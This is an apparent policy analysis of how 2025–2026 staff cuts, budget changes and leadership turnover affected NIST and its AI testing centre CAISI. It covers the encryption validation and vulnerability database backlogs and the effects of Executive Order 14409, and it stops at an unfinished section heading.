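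These offers quickly shrank the Computer Security Division, which writes NIST's guidance on cryptography, access control and related subjects. In February 2025 it had 95 federal employees, more than any other NIST division, and 65 contractors and guest researchers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that spring that the division had lost more than 20% of its federal employees, or at least 20 people, through the three schemes. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, who had joined NIST in 2004, left on 30 April, and his deputy, Jon Boyens, became acting chief. Tim Hall, who led the group that tests and validates security products, and David Ferraiolo, who led the group on secure systems and applications, left in the same round, along with about ten others. The cryptography team lost only one person.

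The division does not test AI models for dangerous abilities, but its work on access control bears on the security of AI agents.

CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) gives the best figures for NIST as a whole. Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told a federal advisory board in January 2026 that NIST had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office, through initiatives such as resignations and "voluntary deferments". His own laboratory had a headcount of 289 and had lost about 89 employees over the previous year.

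CyberScoop's wording suggests that 289 is the current headcount, which would mean the laboratory had about 378 people before the losses and lost about 24% of them. If 289 is instead the number before the losses, the share is 31%. Neither percentage accounts for any new staff the laboratory hired during the year.

| Unit | Staff before | Lost | Share lost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | About 3,400 | More than 700 | About 21% | January 2025 to January 2026 |
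| Information Technology Laboratory | About 378 | About 89 | About 24% | The year to January 2026 |
| Computer Security Division | 95 | At least 20 | More than 20% | February to spring 2025 |

The rows overlap because the division is part of the laboratory, which is part of NIST, so their figures can't be added together. Stine did not say how many people had resigned, retired early or been dismissed. His description suggests that most left voluntarily, at least formally, though some may have accepted an offer because they expected to lose their jobs anyway. In spring 2025 NIST employees were still waiting for a reorganisation and a "reduction in force", the government's term for laying off permanent staff. CyberScoop's account of the January meeting mentions neither.

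How staff leave affects which expertise an agency loses. Dismissing probationary employees removes the newest people, who in AI may have the most recent experience of the technology. Early retirement is open only to people with long service, so it removes those who know how NIST's older guidance came about and whom to ask for help outside the agency. Managers also have less control over which skills they lose when people volunteer to leave.

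### CAISI's own headcount

Stine's figures do not show how many people CAISI lost, if any. The 24% figure is for the Information Technology Laboratory, which does not include CAISI. The best available indication of CAISI's size is from Transformer, which reported in summer 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff.

There is some evidence that CAISI kept important staff. In the same article, Transformer said the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who was still its head of AI safety. Recruiting more such people is difficult. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted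 the centre to be able to hire talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

### What the White House requested and what Congress provided

The president sends Congress a budget request each year, but money comes only from an appropriation, which is a law passed by Congress. The American fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

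NIST's total budget is a poor guide to what the agency can spend on its own work because Congress adds earmarks, sums for particular projects chosen by members of Congress, and many of these projects are outside NIST. The American Institute of Physics leaves earmarks out of most of its figures for this reason (*FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology*, 2026). The most relevant account for AI is Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which pays for NIST's laboratories and CAISI. The table shows this account with and without earmarks, in millions of dollars.

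| Fiscal year and stage | NIST total | Laboratory account | Laboratory account without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 1,460.0 | 1,080 | 857 |
| 2025, enacted | 1,156.9 | 857.2 | 857.2 |
| 2026, requested | 833.4 | 708.7 | 708.7 |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 1,249.2 | 843.9 |
| 2027, requested | 853.9 | 729.2 | 729.2 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 1,299.8 | – | 725 |
| 2027, Senate committee draft | About 1,100 | – | – |

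NIST's total funding fell by 21% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Almost exactly the same share of its staff left, but the match is a coincidence. Congress funded most agencies in 2025 by extending the previous year's amounts without the earmarks. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) attributes NIST's reductions to this change, which removed $223 million from the laboratory account and $80 million from construction. These two reductions account for the whole fall, and funding for the laboratories' own work stayed the same.

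For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed $833.4 million, including $708.7 million for the laboratories. The total was about $324 million less than the year before. The Department of Commerce's *FY2026 Presidents Budget Request Control Table* (2025) gives the same figure for the laboratories. But according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the White House wanted to keep federal funding for AI and quantum research at the previous year's level.

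Neither chamber accepted the cut. A House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, as MeriTalk reported, and the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.6 billion. The law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026 provided $1,847.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That was 60% more than in 2025, but $663 million of it was earmarks. Without them, NIST received $1,183.9 million, an increase of about 2%, all of which went to buildings. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* notes that basic construction money rose to $128 million after reports of worsening conditions at NIST's facilities.

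The laboratories received $13.3 million (1.6%) less for their own work than in 2025, according to budget slides from NIST (2026). In January, Stine called the cut "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen. If costs had risen by 3%, the laboratories would have needed about $883 million to buy what they bought the year before, and the real shortfall would have been about $39 million.

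A fifth of the staff left because of how the administration managed the federal workforce. Most or all of them left before Congress passed the 2026 budget, and even a $39 million shortfall would not explain so many departures. Congress could keep NIST's funding almost level without preventing them.

Congress tried to limit further losses. MeriTalk reported that the 2026 law bars agencies from shifting money in ways that would cut more than 5% of a programme's employees or funding without congressional approval. It also bars them from using money saved on personnel to change programmes that Congress has approved. These limits came a year after the "Fork in the Road" email. They restrict how agencies use money, so they probably would not have stopped employees from resigning, and they do not require NIST to replace anyone.

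An appropriation can also take months to reach the people meant to spend it. NIST has to submit a plan for using the money, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed that the executive branch was still reviewing the 2026 plan on 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

### The unfinished budget for 2027

The administration asked for even larger cuts for fiscal 2027, at least on paper. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, puts the request for NIST at $853.9 million, 54% below the 2026 total. Two-thirds of the difference is earmarks that the administration did not ask to repeat. Without earmarks, the cut is 28% for the agency and 14% for the laboratories. More than half of the agency's 28% cut comes from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers. The closure would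 remove 89 NIST positions, coincidentally the same as the number of people who had already left the Information Technology Laboratory.

The House Appropriations Committee had rejected the cut to the laboratories a year earlier, but the bill it reported on 15 May 2026 would give them $725 million outside earmarks, while keeping the manufacturing programme. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts this at $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the White House had requested. If Congress passed the bill, the laboratories would face their first large budget cut since 2025, after NIST had already lost about a fifth of its staff.

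The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft in November. It would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary lists AI among the fields the money should support but has no separate figure for CAISI or for earmarks. Even if none of the $1.1 billion were earmarked, NIST would have less than the $1.184 billion it received for 2026, excluding earmarks.

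Neither proposal was law by mid-November. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the Senate committee's chair had not said whether or when members would debate its bills. The government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December.

### The money for AI and for CAISI

NIST's AI funding has followed a different course from its overall budget. In March 2024, under Biden, NIST (2024) asked for $47.7 million more for AI research, testing and standards in fiscal 2025, and 44 new positions. Congress kept the laboratories' own funding flat that year, so the expansion got no additional money. NIST began 2025 with a smaller AI programme than it had planned, before the Trump administration had made any cuts.

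For fiscal 2026 Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI, including up to $10 million to "expand" CAISI. FedScoop reports that the centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, so "expand" is misleading. The $10 million is also a maximum, and NIST may spend less. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding for NIST in fiscal 2027, describes the same $10 million as an allocation.

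In its 2027 budget request, the administration proposed expanding CAISI while cutting most of the rest of NIST. The centre's budget would rise by $16 million to $27 million, which implies that it already had about $11 million, slightly more than Congress had named. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. NIST's total for AI would rise to $73 million, with 34 new positions, but the House Science Committee briefing does not assign all of these to CAISI. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million.

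The increase is still a request. A separate House bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026), but the centre could not receive the money until Congress also appropriated it.

Transformer reports that CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The General Services Administration runs this fund to help federal agencies replace old computer systems and improve their technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers have prioritized projects that repay the full amount since May 2025. CAISI may therefore have to repay much of the loan from later budgets, so the loan is less secure than a permanent increase of $5 million a year.

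### How the American centre compares with others

Published comparisons with Britain differ because of the loan. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and another report puts it at eight times. UK AISI's budget was £66 million a year in 2025, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times CAISI's funding with the loan, 8.8 times the $10 million appropriation alone, and 8.0 times the $11 million implied by the administration's request.

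The table sets these figures beside what other governments have announced. The dollar amounts are approximate.

| Body | Money | Per year in US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (2025) | $88 million | More than three times CAISI's |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million appropriation, plus half of a $10 million loan (2026) | $15 million | No separate figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (announced 2024) | $7 million | No separate figure |
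| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) | Period not specified | No separate figure |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure | – | More than 125 (2025) |

Britain is the exception in this group. CAISI has more money than Canada's institute but, unlike it, has to deal with most of the world's leading AI developers. The EU AI Office's staff enforce a law as well as test models, so its headcount is not a fair measure of its testing capacity. The institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to larger public bodies or universities, so their own budgets are hard to separate. Announcements like these also do not show whether an institute has since grown or shrunk. Governments would have to publish comparable figures each year to show that. The American losses are much better documented than changes elsewhere.

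The comparison with Britain also depends on which American body one chooses. UK AISI does testing, research and evaluation tool development in one institute, while other parts of NIST do some of the corresponding American work. UK AISI has about 1.6 times the $55 million that Congress provided for all of NIST's AI work. For testing unreleased models, it is still better to compare UK AISI with CAISI alone, because that testing is CAISI's job.

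UK AISI has nearly six times the money and more than three times the staff, so it has up to about twice as much to spend per employee. It can use the difference for higher salaries, outside research or computing power.

### Changes at the top

NIST and its AI centre have both changed leaders repeatedly since the beginning of 2025.

| Person | Position | What happened | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
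| Laurie Locascio | Director of NIST | Left at the start of 2025 | To lead ANSI |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Announced her departure in early February 2025 | None reported |
| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI | Left in April 2026, after four days | Earlier work at Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI | Started in April 2026, resigned in July | None reported |
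| Arvind Raman | Acting director of CAISI | Took over from Fall | Already director of NIST |

Locascio and Kelly both left before the reports of mass dismissals, so neither the AI Safety Institute nor NIST had a permanent leader when staff learned of the plan. NIST did not get one until 18 May 2026, when the Senate confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University.

Burns had the shortest tenure. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic and that he was asked to resign. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. A government can reasonably worry about a director testing his recent employer's models. But few people outside the leading developers have experience of building such models, and Christiano had worked for OpenAI. Ruling out candidates from one of the main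 developers would leave the White House with fewer qualified people to choose from.

Fall came from government instead. He had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, and he stayed at the centre for three months. According to the Associated Press, the head of NIST was still the centre's acting director in November 2026, so the centre had apparently gone about four months without a permanent director.

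## What fewer staff do to the work

By January 2026 NIST had lost about a fifth of its staff, and its Information Technology Laboratory had lost about a quarter. Their output may have fallen by less than that if managers dropped the least useful projects first or the remaining staff found quicker methods. It may have fallen by more if someone who left was the only person who knew how to do a task, or if requests were already arriving almost as fast as staff could handle them.

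### How losing staff can reduce output

| Effect of losing staff | Evidence at NIST |
|---|---|
| Managers drop or narrow projects | Direct, from a laboratory director, but without a list of projects |
| Requests wait longer | Direct, from the manager of encryption validation |
| Unwritten knowledge disappears | By analogy with the scoring of software flaws; otherwise predictions |
| Seats on standards committees stay empty | Not examined, because attendance lists are private |
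| Recruiting becomes harder | Absent for the cuts themselves; low pay is a known obstacle |
| Staff rely more on companies' data and drafts | Direct for software flaws; unclear for AI |

Stine, the laboratory's director, also told the federal advisory board in January 2026 that the constraints were "forcing a very focused discussion on prioritization". According to CyberScoop, he promised adequate resources for emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, which include AI, but did not name the projects that would get less. If he did so, the laboratory's AI work probably suffered less than its other work. A scientist who had stayed in the Computer Security Division expected a general decline. Fierce Electronics' *NIST departures expected to hurt electronics standards, with latest in cyber* quotes him predicting that NIST's groups "will just do less".

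Departing staff also take unwritten knowledge with them, such as why a committee rejected a definition or which outside expert to call about an odd result. Within weeks of the departures, Nick Reese, a former policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted to Cybersecurity Dive that this loss would reduce the number, scope and impact of the NIST research projects that industry uses.

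The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a review of NIST's database of software flaws, provides the closest thing to a test of how easily trained staff can be replaced. Three of the inspector general's cybersecurity specialists used a written specification to score the severity of 69 flaws. Two of them scored each flaw, and their ratings were identical for only 8. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, but it gave no agreement rate for them. The experiment still suggests that a newcomer with the specification cannot immediately replace a trained analyst.

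Empty committee seats are harder to investigate without ISO's attendance lists. Neither Stine nor the former officials who spoke to reporters mentioned unfilled seats.

Hiring was difficult before the cuts and still is. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The think tank IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, for CAISI's technical staff and says senior researchers would need more. The departures may also have discouraged candidates, but outsiders can't check this unless NIST publishes data on applications and refusals.

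The government can work around the pay problem by borrowing staff from companies. Government Executive (2026) describes the U.S. Tech Force, through which companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir lend employees to the government for limited terms and keep their jobs open. A borrowed engineer may know more about current models than anyone NIST could hire. But if CAISI asked a Meta employee to test Meta's model, that person would be judging the company they would soon return to.

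Institutes can also use other organisations' tests. CAISI has agreements with Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and others that give it access to their private benchmarks. In October 2026 Scale, which supplies data to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark as a way to help agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. A specialist company may write better chemistry questions than a small government team could, but the team may no longer have anyone able to check them. There is no evidence that this has happened at CAISI, and the centre might have sought such partnerships even with a full staff.

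### Why delays can grow faster than staff shrink

Suppose an office can review ten products a month and receives seven. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of products the office can review in a month and λ is the number it receives. Here T is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a month, which is ten days. If the office loses 24% of its capacity, it can review only 7.6 products a month. T is then 1/(7.6 − 7), or about 50 days. A cut of a quarter has made the average time five times as long.

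This happens because the delay depends on spare capacity, which has fallen from 3 products a month to 0.6. The office needs that spare capacity to catch up after a busy week or a difficult case. The table shows how the same 24% cut affects offices that start with different workloads.

| Requests as a share of original capacity | Average time before | Average time after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
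| 50% | 6 days | 12 days | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 7.5 days | 19 days | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 10 days | 50 days | 5 times |
| 75% | 12 days | 300 days | 25 times |
| 80% | 15 days | No stable average | The queue keeps growing |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for NIST. The formula assumes that products arrive at random, that review times vary randomly in a particular way, and that the office reviews one product at a time. It also assumes that capacity falls in proportion to staff and that companies keep submitting products at the same rate. In practice, managers move people to the longest queue, and some companies give up when the wait gets too long. Even if every assumption held, the queue would take several years to reach its new average.

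Staff cuts affect work with a fixed deadline differently. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, CAISI's testers cannot take five times as long, so they have to test less. If they check 73 runs of a cyber test instead of 96, the margin of error near a success rate of 50% widens only from about 10 percentage points to 11.5. The loss is more serious if they drop a whole subject, such as biology, because they learn nothing about it. In either case, an outsider who saw only the evaluation's date would not know that testing had been reduced.

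### Encryption validation: a backlog that shrank

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security check the encryption in products that their governments buy. A laboratory tests the product, and government staff then review the results. Until recently, they had to read hundreds of pages of technical documents, some in unsearchable files. According to David Hawes, who manages the programme, junior staff usually did this work.

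The last 30 reviews before January 2026 took an average of 348 days each, although the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. The average can be longer than the backlog because it covers a whole project, and a product that finished in January 2026 probably joined the queue when it was longer. Hawes told the advisory board that the programme had reduced the backlog "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed.

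Under the formula's assumptions, losing staff should have lengthened the wait. But the improvement covers about five years before January 2026, and most of the departures came in the last of those years. CyberScoop gives no figure for the end of 2024, so the backlog may have fallen quickly until then and slowly, or not at all, afterwards.

Changes in method probably made up for some of the lost staff. Hawes described the reliance on manual review as recent history, and automation and simpler procedures can take over part of the reading. He aims to cut the process to days, though he suggested this would be difficult with the current staff. People still have to write the software, check that it works and deal with the products it cannot handle. Canadian reviewers may also have taken on more of the work. Without yearly counts of reviewers and submissions, it is impossible to tell how much each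 change contributed.

Hawes has an interest in a larger team, but he was reporting a success, and he can judge better than any outsider what the missing people would have done. His account is good evidence that a staff cut can slow an improvement without reversing it. The delay matters because the government plans to deprecate older encryption such as RSA by 2030 and replace it with methods that should resist quantum computers. If reviews still took 348 days, a company that submitted a product at the start of January 2029 would wait until mid-December for approval. NIST had tested its first product with the new methods only a few weeks before the meeting.

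### The National Vulnerability Database: a backlog with older causes

The National Vulnerability Database's problems began a year before the cuts, although they look like the clearest case of damage from them. The database is a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. NIST adds details to each entry, including the flaw's severity and the product versions affected, a process it calls enrichment. Security teams feed these details into software that ranks which flaws to fix first.

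Contractors do the enrichment. In January 2021 a larger company bought NIST's contractor, making the contractor ineligible for the next contract, which NIST had reserved for small businesses. The inspector general found that NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024. Enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May but did not have a fully trained team until November. In the same fiscal year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended its support, worth nearly $3.8 million, or about half the database's budget.

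By the start of June 2024, about 13,000 flaws were awaiting enrichment. NIST promised to clear them by the end of September, which would have required enriching about 6,200 entries a month. It has never enriched more than 5,000 in a month, and the inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have completed about 5,300. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000.

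Here NIST was receiving more work than it could do, as in the last row of the table above. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. The inspector general expects more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026. If NIST had kept its old policy and 2025 pace, the backlog would have grown by at least another 18,000.

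The inspector general blamed the growth on poor management. NIST had no strategic plan for the database. Its analysts spent time on severity scores that nearly 80% of the organisations submitting flaws already supplied. CISA had started its own enrichment programme with the same contractor, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. NIST also took longer than the inspector general's standard of one working day to enrich 34% of 226 flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

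NIST accepted all six recommendations but objected to much of the reasoning. Its lawyers argued that the inspector general had ignored legal duties behind the scoring, and that the laboratories' budget had fallen by about $20 million between fiscal 2023 and 2024. They also pointed out that NIST had found one-off sums of $2.285 million and $2 million for the database over two years. Together, these would replace about 56% of two years of CISA's funding. They attributed part of the backlog to AI, which they said had led to the rapid discovery of more flaws.

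Unlike the gradual rise in submissions, the lapsed contract can explain why enrichment stopped in one month. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so better planning alone might not have prevented a backlog.

The 2025 departures contributed at most a little to this. The analysts were not federal employees, and they completed more work that year than ever before. The division that runs the database lost its chief and more than a fifth of its federal staff. Those losses could have slowed the planning that the inspector general found missing, but he did not list them among the causes.

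After the contract for analysts at its National Vulnerability Database lapsed, NIST needed three months to sign a new one and another six to train the new team. More than a year after that, it still had not caught up. A testing institute that lost its cyber team might face a similar delay, although the lapse removed almost all of the database's analysts at once, while a staff cut usually leaves someone to train the newcomers.

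In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to exploit and on those in critical software or software the federal government uses (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). It still lists the others but labels them "Not Scheduled" (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). It also stopped routinely checking the severity scores that submitters provide.

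NIST had earlier warned that scores from software companies may be biased, since a company can have reasons to play down its own mistakes. The inspector general replied that NIST had offered no evidence of this. Companies that use the database now depend more on what suppliers say about their own products. NIST made this choice because it had too few analysts for the number of flaws, the same pressure a staff cut would create.

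Later backlog figures will be hard to compare with the 27,000, because NIST can now shorten the list by deciding not to schedule entries. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency was still looking for a longer-term solution in August, when it asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research into software flaws. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the wider system for reporting flaws.

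### What happened to the AI work

There is no public count of how many people CAISI lost, so the evidence has to come from its output. NIST's list of the centre's news and publications has about ten entries from mid-2024 to January 2025. The next entry refers to the AI Action Plan, so it dates from late July 2025 at the earliest. About ten more follow by spring 2026.

The gap in announcements lasted at least six months, a period that included the change of president, the reported plan for mass dismissals and the centre's renaming. It is the clearest sign of a disruption, but new administrations often hold back announcements while they decide what they want, and Axios reported during those months that the institute's staff were still working. The list records only what the centre announced, which may differ from what it did.

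At least one document seems to have stalled. The institute published a first draft of guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, but the list contains no final version. This may be because staff left or because the new leadership did not want the guidelines. Trump had revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's early work, and when Lutnick announced CAISI, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to the Department of Commerce.

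The revision of the AI RMF is also slow. NIST was still working on it eleven months after the AI Action Plan ordered it, although NIST had produced the whole Generative AI Profile within nine months of Biden's order. The plan requires only removing references to a few subjects, which should be easier than writing the profile. The revision could still take longer if NIST is making other changes or waiting for political approval.

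In its March 2026 presentation, NIST gave no deadline for the revised framework or for its guidelines on agent security, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether that work is late. One of the few dated items was a set of tools and data for testing deepfake detectors, which NIST planned to release in September 2026.

CAISI's testing is the best evidence that the work has not collapsed. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on an annual appropriation that had stayed at $10 million since fiscal 2024. The evaluation count comes from NIST's announcement of its new agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) repeats the count but attributes it to NIST, so it is not independent confirmation. NIST published no list, and outsiders can identify only a handful of the evaluations, such as those of DeepSeek's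 models and the joint tests with the UK.

The total is plausible but less informative than it seems. If CAISI began counting when it signed its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two evaluations a month. NIST gave no yearly breakdown, so the rate could have doubled or halved after the departures of 2025. The total also counts a quick run of existing benchmarks the same as weeks of work on an unreleased model. Although the appropriation was flat, CAISI also received part of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

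Other evidence suggests that the centre continued to function. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in summer 2026 that it was still doing testing and research as it had since the Biden administration. By the end of July, CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, according to NIST. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST as a whole also launched a new testing programme, AITE, that July. An agency that could no longer do AI research would be unlikely to start such a programme.

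The centre may still be too small for what the government asks of it. IFP estimated the cost of CAISI's assigned tasks and put a "limited" version of the centre at $26 million a year, compared with about $15 million now. Even this version could not build AI incidents into industry standards or actively protect developers' technology from security threats, and it could do little for a planned centre where banks and utilities would share reports of AI-enabled attacks. At IFP's rates for salaries, overheads, contracts and computing, $15 million would pay for about 33 technical staff.

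IFP, which wants a larger budget for CAISI, compares the centre with its tasks rather than with the centre's own past, so its estimate cannot show what the cuts changed. CAISI has also done more on incidents than IFP's description of a limited centre suggests, since it helped to write the voluntary practices of 2026. Those practices are guidance, though, and a consensus standard on the same subject would need people to attend meetings for years.

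### Why the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate

Staff left as NIST was receiving new instructions. The AI Action Plan directly names NIST in more than 25 of its 90-plus recommended actions, according to the agency's March 2026 presentation. Some matched work already under way, such as the science of evaluation. Others were new, including tests of Chinese models for Communist Party narratives and standards for secure data centres. If an older project slowed down in late 2025, its staff might have resigned or been reassigned to one of these actions.

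CAISI's leadership also changed repeatedly. A centre without a permanent director can struggle to settle a dispute with a developer or commit to a two-year project, even if no researcher leaves. When the White House blocks a report from publication, the public sees less output even though staff have done the work.

As AI models get stronger, they take more effort to evaluate, so a team of constant size would cover less each year. But they can also save staff time. CAISI has used a model to search old transcripts for cheating, and NIST has been introducing coding assistants and automatic meeting notes for its staff. No published figures show whether the time saved exceeds the extra work.

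Staffing cuts may also take time to affect published documents. The original AI Risk Management Framework took two years to write, so some documents that NIST published in 2026 may rest largely on work by people who had already left. Their absence would affect later documents or prevent revisions from starting. Cuts affect testing sooner, because a team that loses its only biologist lacks that expertise when it tests the next model.

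Comparing teams inside NIST would avoid some of these problems. The cryptography group lost one person while the rest of its division lost many, and both had the same director and budget rules. If NIST published each team's staff hours, requests received and projects finished, researchers could see whether the groups that lost more people slowed down more. The inspector general could reconstruct the vulnerability database's history month by month because its entries are public. Most of CAISI's test results are confidential, so an outside researcher would need the centre's cooperation to do the same there.

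## The 2026 halt to public reports and the White House's new role

In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of AI models, and only one seems to have appeared since. CAISI continued testing models, but security agencies began building their own classified testing process, and by November CAISI's officials had reportedly been asked to answer to a White House office. Several of these details come from journalists' unnamed sources, so the table shows the evidence for each.

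| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Public notice |
| By 11 May | The notice disappears from the Commerce Department's website | Reporters checked the site; the White House's part rests on unnamed sources |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| By 9 June | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
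| July | CAISI publishes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | Published report |
| 3 August | The White House declares its voluntary testing framework complete | An unnamed official speaking for the White House |
| 4 August | News outlets report that the White House will keep the framework private | Three unnamed sources; the framework was still unpublished on 10 September |
| Autumn | The Office of the National Cyber Director refuses to release key documents on the framework | Its letter to the group that sued |
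| By 8 November | CAISI's officials receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
| 24 November | CAISI publishes draft guidance on testing | Published draft |

### The missing notice

The May notice was an ordinary press release about agreements to test models before they are released. By 11 May its link led to an error page, and it later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no explanation. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. The Hindustan Times also ran the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

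The removal hid little from the public, because a press-release service still carried the full text. But it suggests that the White House wanted to settle who was in charge of testing before CAISI announced more tests.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns cybersecurity. He gave the leading roles to the Treasury, to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, and to CISA, which protects civilian government networks.

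| Body | Role in the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps to design the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| NSA | Helps to design the tests and the framework; its director has the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| CISA | Helps to design the tests and the framework; issues directives to protect civilian federal systems |
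| NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework on behalf of the commerce secretary |
| CAISI | None by name |

In the clearinghouse, the agencies work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that take part voluntarily. They look for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. This work is similar to that of NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which Trump does not mention in the order.

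The order's "classified benchmarking process" tests models' cyber abilities in secret. Only people with a security clearance and a reason to know may see the classified parts of a benchmark, which could include the tasks, the scores and the pass mark. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a June letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share them. The order's wording is ambiguous, but the director's decision more naturally refers to the threshold than to sharing the assessments.

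Suppose, hypothetically, that the threshold were finishing a secret cyber range in half of all attempts, and that a model finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for the agencies to be confident that the model had reached the threshold. Any statistician could point this out if the test were public, but if it is classified, even the developer may not learn how many attempts the agencies made.

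Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public launch may be much later. Trump also ruled out treating this part of the order as authority for a compulsory licence or clearance. TNW, a technology news site, reports that an earlier plan would have required a 90-day review.

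The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps. Trump's order did not define a covered model or provide new money for the work, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. Major developers could also decline to take part, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

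CAISI keeps several functions even though the order leaves it out. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so they don't include its work on biological and chemical weapons, its technical guidance or its support for standards. It also has its own agreements with developers. Some officials complained that Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times article. The two clearly overlap on cyber testing, where CAISI has the weaker position because its parent agency only gives advice.

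The order does not bar civilian agencies from publishing their results, and it does not change agencies' existing legal powers. The halt to publication therefore came from how officials chose to carry out the order.

### The instruction to stop publishing

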